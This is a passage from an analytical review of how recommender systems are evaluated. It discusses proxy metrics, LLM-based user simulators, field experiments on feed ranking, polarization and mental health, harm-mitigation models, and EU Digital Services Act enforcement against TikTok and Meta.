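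Suppose 60 of 1,000 versions deserve to be launched. At these rates, the index would identify 39 of them, miss 21, and wrongly select about 10 others. It would be right 97% of the time, but a rule that never launched anything would be right 94% of the time. The high rate of agreement is therefore little evidence that the index can identify the versions worth launching.

Netflix's index predicted an outcome using only early readings of that same outcome. The workshop's experts found that this simple choice is often hard to beat, and they distrusted elaborate indices that nobody could explain. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare rules for deciding what to launch. As a result, the company adopted a new combined metric, which it has since calculated for 257 tests.

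*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that metrics that respond more readily in the short term tend to be worse at detecting changes in the long-term outcome. Clicks, for example, respond within hours but may not predict well whether someone will still use the app next year. A metric can also be reliable on average but not for some users, so *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes checking each user segment separately. Pinterest's one-second cut-off for abandoned Pins failed in a similar way.

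### Simulated users

Unlike a live test, a simulation can give everyone the old system, then start again and give the same people the new one. Brennan and colleagues could measure symbiosis bias only because they had run their simulated recommenders this way. Simulations are also inexpensive, and their bad recommendations harm nobody. *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022) presents RecLab, a simulator for studying how feedback loops affect the usual tests on fixed data.

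In most older simulators, researchers write the rules for how users respond. Newer ones use language models. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, created a simulated user for each real person by inferring a personality and tastes from that person's history. They also generated a month of daily life, including activities, locations, moods and budgets, and summarised it for the model. The simulated user then browses pages of recommendations and decides what to open and when to leave. The simulated users in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) can look at images and grow tired.

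Bougie and colleagues checked their simulator against 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. The number of pages visited in the simulator correlated with the real number better than in earlier simulators. They then used the simulator to choose settings for a live recommender, and the average share of items that users viewed rose from 0.521 to 0.589. With settings chosen using a standard accuracy measure, the share reached 0.535.

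This is useful evidence that simulated users can help engineers decide which versions are worth testing on people. But the researchers used a rank correlation, which measures only how well the simulator ordered the versions. If the simulator predicts 4, 5 and 6 pages for three versions and real users visit 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the correlation is 1, although the predicted differences are ten times too large.

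The checks on realism are weaker. GPT-4o, a language model, judged how human the simulated users seemed and whether they acted in character. It can recognise a plausible story about a tired commuter choosing dinner, but that doesn't show that a real commuter would choose the same meal. The simulated users also sometimes invented facts about rare or recently added items, which are the ones a platform most needs to learn about.

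Comparing a simulator with past tests can validate it only for outcomes that those tests measured. A simulated user might report regret after an evening of gambling clips, but without data on real people's regret, nobody can tell whether the report is accurate. The same is true of preference shifts. If a simulated left-wing user becomes more partisan after seeing right-wing posts, the language model may be reproducing research findings from its training data. Bougie and colleagues recommend using simulated users to complement feedback from real people, not replace it.

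### What platforms rarely measure

When platforms talk about long-term outcomes, they usually mean business outcomes. The standard problem in *Evaluating for the Long Term* is to predict the number of daily users six months after a ranking change. Like any measure of retention, that number can't show whether people keep using the platform because it benefits them or out of habit.

An ordinary click log doesn't record sleep, regret, loneliness or money lost to bad purchases. Krauth notes that even a platform's own researchers can observe happiness and content quality only through indirect measures such as clicks and ratings. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few users. If a new feed makes 1% of users sleep half an hour less each night and doesn't affect anyone else, average sleep falls by only 18 seconds a night.

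Rare injuries are even harder to detect. Suppose one user in a million is hurt by a product during a test under the old ranking, and a new ranking doubles that risk. With 10 million users in each group, the platform would expect 10 injuries under the old ranking and 20 under the new one. Even if the platform learned of every injury, that difference could still be due to chance.

Some of the people affected are missing from the test. Short experiments include mostly active users and leave out people who have given up on the app and don't open it during those weeks. Tests that split only users into groups also don't measure how creators and advertisers respond.

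Cost explains part of this neglect. Krauth gives the example of testing whether unfamiliar content makes people happier. Several teams might have to alter a large software system for a result that is hard to measure, and the experiment could reduce revenue while it ran. Companies may also hesitate to look for harm because they would then have a record of what they found. Facebook's researchers warned the company about the effects of its 2018 ranking change, and the Wall Street Journal reported their warnings three years later.

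## What field experiments show about effects on users

Researchers have altered the feeds of thousands of volunteers and surveyed them afterwards to find out whether a feed changes people's politics or mood. Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Participants usually rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party's supporters 75 and the other party's 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

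### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 American presidential election, academics and Meta staff jointly ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes*, 2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change.

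The chronological feed showed users less abuse, which might soften their feelings toward the other side, but more political and untrustworthy posts, which might harden them. These effects could cancel out, so a total effect near zero doesn't show that each kind of content is harmless.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber theory over the same three months. They demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics for a randomly chosen subset of their 23,377 participants. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacement content came from sources that leaned neither way, and people became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers found no measurable effect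 on eight attitudes, including affective polarization, and could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more in each.

Politics is a small part of most people's Facebook feeds, so the treatment was milder than it sounds. For the typical user, 6.9% of posts were political, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. Someone who sees 300 posts a day would see about 11 like-minded political posts, and cutting those by a third would remove about four.

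Meta's involvement is a concern. According to Nyhan and colleagues, the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, took no payment from Meta, and had an agreement that Meta could not block publication. These terms protected the reporting of results, but Meta still controlled the ranking that the control group saw.

### An unusual baseline

That ranking changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

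Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed were untrustworthy, compared with 59 in the ranked feed. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked figure by 24%, the ordinary ranking would have shown 59/0.76, or about 78. That is still fewer than in the chronological feed, but the measures would account for nearly half of the apparent difference.

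This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the lower share began on 3 November, covering 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

The criticism affects the polarization result less directly. If Facebook's ordinary ranking makes people more hostile, comparing a chronological feed with a toned-down ranking could miss that effect. Outsiders can't check this because Meta has not disclosed the timing and effects of most of the measures. Tech Policy Press's *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* (2024) reports that the study's researchers stand by their results and had cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested.

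The dispute matters because others have drawn broad conclusions from this research. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. The review covers much more than one experiment, but the 2020 comparison only weakly supports a claim about Facebook's ranking in ordinary times.

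### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had already been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off.

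| | Began chronological: stayed | Began chronological: algorithm on | Began algorithmic: stayed | Began algorithmic: algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

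Across all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no significant effect, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an equally large shift back. Neither switch changed party identification or affective polarization. The conservative shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

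The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and cut news organisations' share of the feed from 26.7% to 11.3%. It also led some users to follow conservative activists, which could explain why switching it off had so little effect. After people had used the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts available in their chronological feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher, which implies a rise from about 15% to 24%. Someone who then returned to the chronological feed would still have the higher share, because switching off the algorithm does not undo follows. Long-time users of the algorithm had probably followed such accounts years earlier.

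Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same process may help explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effects on Facebook and Instagram, where people had long used ranked feeds.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Only 556 people who began with the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% amounts to about ten people. More people changed their views than started following conservative accounts, so the posts in the algorithmic feed probably had a direct effect too.

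People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more often had a degree than those who kept the default, and they may also respond differently. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute. A better test would switch the algorithm on for chronological users and then off again, to see whether their opinions moved back.

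### Pushing hostile posts down the feed

A browser extension can reorder a feed after the platform sends it, so researchers can test rankings that no company offers. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X during the 2024 American election campaign. A revised version appeared in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

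A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. A post counted as polarizing if it expressed at least four. For example, a post would qualify if it called the other party evil, rejected any deal with it, excused violence against it and praised a candidate who would ignore an election result. About a tenth of the posts in the average participant's feed counted as polarizing.

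The 1,256 people who completed the study kept their usual feed for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed for some participants, added more of them for others, and left the control groups' feeds unchanged.

| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to polarizing posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
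| Warmth toward the other party, after the study | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Adding and removing the posts had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the posts themselves influence how people feel about the other side. The size of the influence is much less certain. A 23% increase in exposure seems to have had as large an effect as a 91% cut, which would be strange if the effect simply grew with exposure. The confidence intervals are wide, and either effect could be anywhere from a small fraction of a degree to more than four degrees.

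Participants who saw fewer polarizing posts reported feeling less angry and sad when surveyed inside the feed. This difference had disappeared by the survey after the study. Reposts, likes and time spent did not change significantly.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with about three years of the national trend. A scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) uses the same comparison to argue that a two-degree change is meaningful. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the national trend has lasted for decades, and nobody knows whether this change lasted a month.

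### Five alternative rankings

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects persist for longer and on other platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used an extension to alter Facebook, X and Reddit together for 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned participants to the usual feeds or to one of five rankings:

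- Uprank Bridging raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also demoted insults, moral outrage and similar material.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took an unexpected position.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
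- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics.

Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the treated group would be less polarized than one from the control group about 508 times in 1,000, compared with 500 if the rankings had no effect. The thermometer gap shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side. Stray and colleagues estimate the long-run increase in the United States at about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that increase.

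The estimates for all five rankings had the same sign, but only two were significant on their own: "Add News" (−0.044) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (−0.042). The study had ten primary outcomes, and the pooled polarization result was significant only at the usual 5% level. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one outcome reached that level. The earlier result from Piccardi and colleagues makes a chance finding less likely.

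Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarization without necessarily losing engagement. The increase on X supports this, but the three changes add up to a loss of about 15 seconds a day, and Facebook had the largest loss.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes", which both inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, sometimes in place of posts they might have valued. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had no significant effect on experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

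### Who stayed, and on which screen

Of the 17,095 people who installed the Challenge's extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey, though the researchers had hoped for up to 12,000. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create the difference between them. But the results describe people willing to keep a research extension in their browser, and the treatment might have affected those who left differently.

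The final survey took place in January, so the attitude results reflect only the first three to four of the six months of altered feeds. By then, any novelty had probably worn off.

The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop. For someone who did half their scrolling on a phone, changing both feeds would double the effect to about 0.05 standard deviations, if the effect grew in proportion to exposure. The effect on phones could be larger or smaller, since people who mostly use phones may see different posts and pay less attention to them.

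*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, predicts larger effects if a platform adopts one of the rankings, because less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians would adapt to what the ranking favours. This is plausible, but creators could also learn to write posts that the classifier scores as compassionate but that still attack the same people. Some members of the Challenge team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky and related apps, where researchers could observe such adaptation.

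### Giving extreme users less weight

A small number of very active users write a large share of toxic posts, so a ranking can reduce toxicity by limiting their reach. An eight-week Bluesky experiment with 2,000 participants tested such a ranking alongside an engagement ranking and a chronological feed. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the results.

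Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking amplified moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

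The alternative, called "diversified extremity", demoted the most prolific posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. People saw less toxicity and outrage than with the engagement ranking and judged other users' standards more accurately. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more. Because the ranking made three changes at once, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from limiting extreme users. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the result may not apply to a platform where the two parties argue more.

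### Why the political results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Exposure before the final survey | Feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order | Up to 3 months | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | Up to 3 months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable change, but opinions on issues moved |
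| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more polarizing posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or cooler toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings favouring constructive posts or news | 3–4 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

The experiments that changed how users felt about political parties selected posts by their content. The others selected posts by date, by the source's politics or with X's own algorithm, and each of those feeds still mixed hostile posts with civil ones. Changing the balance between sources is an indirect way to reduce hostility, because a source on either side may post insults or holiday photos.

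The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Meta experiments could detect average changes in affective polarization as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, so a true effect of 0.027, the Challenge's result, could easily have gone undetected.

The studies still disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in people's views on Trump's legal troubles and the war in Ukraine, which were in the news that summer. They suggest that party loyalties are more rigid. The audit by Milli and colleagues found that readers felt worse about the other side just after seeing Twitter's ranked political tweets, and Piccardi and colleagues' in-feed surveys also measured immediate reactions. Such reactions may not lead to lasting change.

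The experiments also differ in platform and date, and none of them tested a present-day feed. Facebook's 2020 ranking included emergency measures against misinformation, and X has since replaced the algorithm it used in 2023.

### Hiding toxic posts and mental health

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health, in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a working paper from the University of Warwick. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that a classifier predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. One control group saw everything, and another had a similar amount of content hidden at random.

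After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people whose feeds had toxic posts hidden. On the questionnaires doctors use for screening, this meant an extra 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so the disruption of the feed does not explain the result. The difference remained at twelve weeks and was similar during the 2024 campaign and in the summer of 2025.

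The researchers mainly attribute the harm to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A rude post from a friend still shows what the friend is thinking about, and most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. The harm was larger for people who mainly used Facebook (0.17) or X (0.21) than for those who mainly used Reddit (0.01), where people gather around topics more than friendships. But the researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first wave's six-week survey, so the loneliness data come from fewer people.

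The finding should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, which is surprisingly large given the small change in average scores. If everyone's score rose by one point, only people already within a point of the threshold would cross it. Either some participants worsened by much more than the average, an unusual number started near the threshold, or chance exaggerated the result.

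Stray and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, found no effect on well-being from their five rankings. One ranking demoted toxic posts, but users could still reach them by scrolling. Demoting posts may avoid the loneliness that hiding them seems to cause, although the studies' different questionnaires could also explain the difference in results. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than influencers' posts.

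### Using a platform and using its ranking

Experiments on quitting social media have found small benefits. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues summarise two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook. Four weeks away before the 2018 midterm elections raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and a break before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by about 0.06 standard deviations. They also cite a study of Facebook's spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006, which found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

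These are effects of the whole platform, not just its ranking algorithm. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also messages, group invitations and friends' photographs, and may spend an hour less sitting down. Facebook launched its News Feed only in September 2006, so most of the harm in the college study must have come from something else. One proposed cause is that students compared themselves unfavourably with their friends.

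Experiments that keep people on the platform and change only the feed come closer to isolating the effect of ranking. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction from switching X's algorithm on or off. Their estimates imply that switching it off improved satisfaction by at most about 0.03 standard deviations, less than either Facebook break did. The estimate for switching it on is less precise and is compatible with a decrease of up to 0.10 standard deviations, as large as the gain from quitting Facebook. Ranking could therefore account for none of the harm or most of it. The comparison also spans different platforms and years.

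### Sleep, habit and adolescents

The experiments on ranking provide little evidence about sleep. Trouble sleeping was one of the depression symptoms that worsened in the Warwick study, but it was a single questionnaire item, and the treatment was hiding toxic posts. The sleep-reminder campaign on the Chinese video app raised late-night viewing. The extra viewing must have replaced some other activity, but Luo and colleagues did not measure how long users slept.

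There is better evidence that ranking makes people use a platform more. Chronological feeds sharply cut the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, and people who switched X's algorithm on were about five percentage points more likely to keep up their use. As with return visits, the extra use could reflect habit or benefit. To tell which, researchers could ask people how much they want to use the app next week, assign them a feed at random, and then measure their use. If ranking widened the gap between planned and actual use, that would be evidence of habit or impulse.

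The biggest gap in this evidence is adolescents. Nyhan, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues recruited only adults, and the average participant in Gauthier and colleagues' study was about 50. The effects on teenagers could differ in either direction, because teenagers may be more sensitive to comparison with friends but may also depend more on the platform for company. The students in the college study were closer in age, but they used a version of Facebook that had no videos and didn't recommend content from strangers.

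Much of the public argument about teenagers therefore relies on correlations. Suppose 30% of teenagers who use social media heavily sleep badly, compared with 20% of light users. Scrolling may keep some of them awake, but others may scroll because they can't sleep, or trouble at school may cause both. Even if researchers showed that the app was responsible, they would still need to separate the effect of its ranking from the effects of its messages and notifications. This distinction also matters in legal claims over harm.

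### What a small average can hide

The Challenge's average effect of 0.027 standard deviations would be the same if 2.7% of people changed by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a new ranking makes 10% of users less lonely by 0.3 standard deviations and another 10% lonelier by the same amount, the average effect is zero. Researchers can look for this by comparing subgroups, and Nyhan and colleagues found no significant differences by ideology, political knowledge or digital literacy. That is reassuring about those groups, but less so about people with an eating disorder or a gambling problem, because few experiments identify them or recruit enough of them to measure an effect.

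Nearly all these experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they largely fail to measure how friends and creators would respond if everyone's ranking changed. A platform could measure more of that response by giving some towns or regions a new ranking for a year and keeping the old one elsewhere.

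## Limits, user controls and legal duties

A platform can make a feed safer by adding limits, without changing the reward that the recommender optimizes. Filters remove some items before ranking, caps restrict how often a theme appears, and poor results on guardrail metrics can stop the launch of a new ranking.

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not make noticeably worse, however much it raises engagement. Suppose a platform won't accept a rise of more than 1% in reported posts, and a test of a new ranking finds a rise of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6% to 1.4%. If the rule blocks only statistically significant increases, the new ranking launches, because the interval includes zero. If the rule requires evidence that the rise is below 1%, the launch stops, because the interval extends above 1%. The second rule is safer but needs larger tests. Neither rule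 protects against harms the platform doesn't measure, and a guardrail on averages could miss harm to a smaller group, like the harm Pinterest's one-second cut-off did to less active users.

A filter usually judges each item on its own, so it can't prevent harm that comes from repetition. Few people would ban a video about feeling lonely, but watching three hundred of them in a week may make someone feel worse. TikTok tries to prevent this with "dispersion" models, which avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that its rules allow but that could cause problems if viewed repeatedly. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok doesn't disclose in its risk report how much repetition the models allow.

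A cap's effect depends on the number chosen. A limit of one sad video in every five would stop sad videos from appearing in a row, but a person who watches 200 videos a day could still see 40 of them. The effect also depends on how the system sorts videos into themes. If it files extreme dieting videos under food, fitness and fashion, the cap applies to each theme separately, so a person could see more of them than if they were all filed under one theme.

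### How a perfect filter can fail

Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model an app that never shows a harmful item. At each step the user either accepts a recommendation or chooses from everything available anywhere, including harmful items on other sites. So

chance of harm = (1 − chance of accepting) × harmful share of the user's other choices

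Suppose the app can show someone either dieting tips or cooking clips, and extreme fasting videos are available elsewhere.

| | Dieting tips | Cooking clips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting | 80% | 70% |
| Harmful share of other choices, at first | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of harm, at first** | **2%** | **3%** |
| Harmful share of other choices, after months | 30% | 10% |
| **Chance of harm, after months** | **6%** | **3%** |

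The system maximises the chance of acceptance minus λ times the chance of harm, where λ is the size of the penalty. If it assumes that tastes never change, dieting tips have both the higher chance of acceptance and the lower chance of harm, so it recommends them whatever the value of λ. Chee and colleagues prove in general that, with fixed tastes, the items people are most likely to accept also minimise harm, so even a heavy penalty leaves the feed unchanged. Once the system allows for the change in taste, the tips score 0.80 − 0.06λ and the cooking clips 0.70 − 0.03λ, so it recommends the clips when λ is above about 3.3.

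In the full model, each choice moves the user's tastes towards the chosen item, while a fixed set of underlying tastes pulls them back. With the paper's usual settings, the new taste is 0.5 × the item + 0.15 × the underlying taste + 0.35 × the current taste. If someone's underlying and current interest in dieting are both 0.2, choosing an item at 1.0 raises their current interest to 0.60. If they keep choosing such items, it settles at about 0.82.

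The researchers prove that an obvious remedy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. This remedy picks the best items for the user's present tastes, works out where those tastes would settle, and repeats. Because each round treats tastes as fixed, it ignores the penalty. The researchers' own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would shift the settled tastes, and uses this to choose items.

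The test used simulated users based on film ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide listed its violence, profanity or other such content as "severe".

| Genre | Tastes treated as fixed: accepted / harmful | Repeated updating: accepted / harmful | New method: accepted / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.8% / 7.1% | 77.4% / 7.0% | 81.0% / 5.5% |
| Science fiction | 74.9% / 5.4% | 74.2% / 5.5% | 81.2% / 3.7% |
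| Fantasy | 60.3% / 4.0% | 66.2% / 3.4% | 64.9% / 3.4% |

The paper states that the new method does better on both measures in every genre, but for fantasy films the simpler remedy led to more accepted recommendations and about the same harm. The headline improvement of up to 77% is relative to random recommendations. The researchers also chose how fast tastes change in the model. Most adults would not call a violent film harmful. The model gives a clear reason why a filter can fail, but it does not provide an estimate of how often filters fail.

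### Buttons, resets and unpersonalised feeds

Users can set their own limits only if the system responds to them, and the European Commission's investigators concluded that TikTok's often does not. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, in the investigators' view, refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while. One reason, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, is that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than explicit requests.

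Suppose a recommender adds one point to a theme's score each time a user watches a video on it to the end, and subtracts ten each time they press "not interested". If a user presses the button once and then finishes eleven more videos on the theme over the next fortnight, its score rises by one point overall. If they watched because they found the videos hard to ignore, the button press was probably better evidence of what they wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective behaviour supports giving the press more weight.

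In a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok called several of the Commission's claims fundamentally inaccurate and said it gives users direct and intuitive control.

The strongest control is an unpersonalised feed, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to an EU official quoted in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). This could mean that people like personalisation, that they can't find the setting, or that the alternative is poor. About a quarter of the people who completed Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had already been using its chronological feed, so low use isn't inevitable, although paid volunteers aren't typical users. One drawback of chronological feeds is that they showed people more untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram.

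### Sliders for values

Value sliders let users choose what they want more or less of while keeping a ranked feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 19 sliders for X, one for each basic value in Epstein and colleagues' study. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user sets each slider between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum. With caring at 1 and wealth at −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 0 on wealth gets 4 points. A post that scores 5 on caring and 6 on wealth gets 5 − 3 = 2 points, so it ranks lower.

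GPT-4o's scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were. The researchers then tested whether people could tell when their own feeds had been reordered to favour a particular value. In the first experiment, 141 people each compared two unlabelled feeds four times. X had ranked one, and the other put posts expressing one of that person's most important values first. Participants identified the reordered feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 89.7% when the value was caring, but 47.1% when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

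In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider later identified their feed correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. If people guess whenever they don't recognise a feed, they recognised theirs in about 45% and 23% of trials. The planned test found no significant decline as people changed more sliders, and the drop after the first slider came from an exploratory analysis, so the best number of sliders remains uncertain.

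The order of posts in the slider feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06). This shows that the rankings differ, but not that current algorithms fail to reflect the values users want to see, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero. The main tests measured recognition and effort, not whether people preferred the new feed or would keep using it. The sliders only reordered posts that X's algorithm had already selected.

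### What Europe's law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires some of these safeguards. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including large online shops as well as social media. Five of the DSA's duties directly concern recommenders.

| Duty | Evidence that would support compliance | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
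| Explain the main factors in the ranking and any options to change them (Article 27) | Removing a factor changes real feeds as much as the explanation implies | A list of factors with no indication of their importance |
| Assess risks, including those from the recommender's design (Article 34) | How often a first video on a sensitive theme leads to a long series, for minors and adults separately | One rating for a broad category of risks |
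| Reduce those risks effectively (Article 35) | Fewer and shorter harmful series than in a comparison group | Counts of deleted videos, or of people who opened a tool |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | Accounts with different viewing histories get the same feed, and ordinary users can find the setting | The setting exists |
| Give qualified researchers access to data (Article 40) | Complete data, delivered promptly, that match what volunteers see on their own screens | The number of approved applications |

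TikTok's 2025 risk report illustrates the difference between the last two columns. It groups repeated themes, overuse, dangerous challenges and other risks under one heading and rates the risk remaining after safeguards as "Medium". Isola notes that the rating draws on removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't be used to judge whether it works. The report also measures how many people adopt user tools but not how the tools change their feeds.

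The best evidence that a safeguard works comes from withholding it from a random group, which can be hard to defend. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had withheld protection against repeated harmful themes from about 10% of its users. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the protection would have saved him. A long-term holdout is reasonable for a new button but much harder to justify for a safeguard meant to protect teenagers at risk. A platform could introduce such a safeguard in stages over a few weeks, starting with the users most at risk, and measure changes in what people see rather than wait for changes in their health.

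### Proceedings over addictive design

The European Commission enforces these duties for the largest platforms. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It judged the app's time-management tools ineffective because people can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because they take time and skill to set up (Society for Computers & Law, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*). In July it made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts Meta's maximum fine at $12 billion.

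The findings of 6 November deal more directly with the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when that content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

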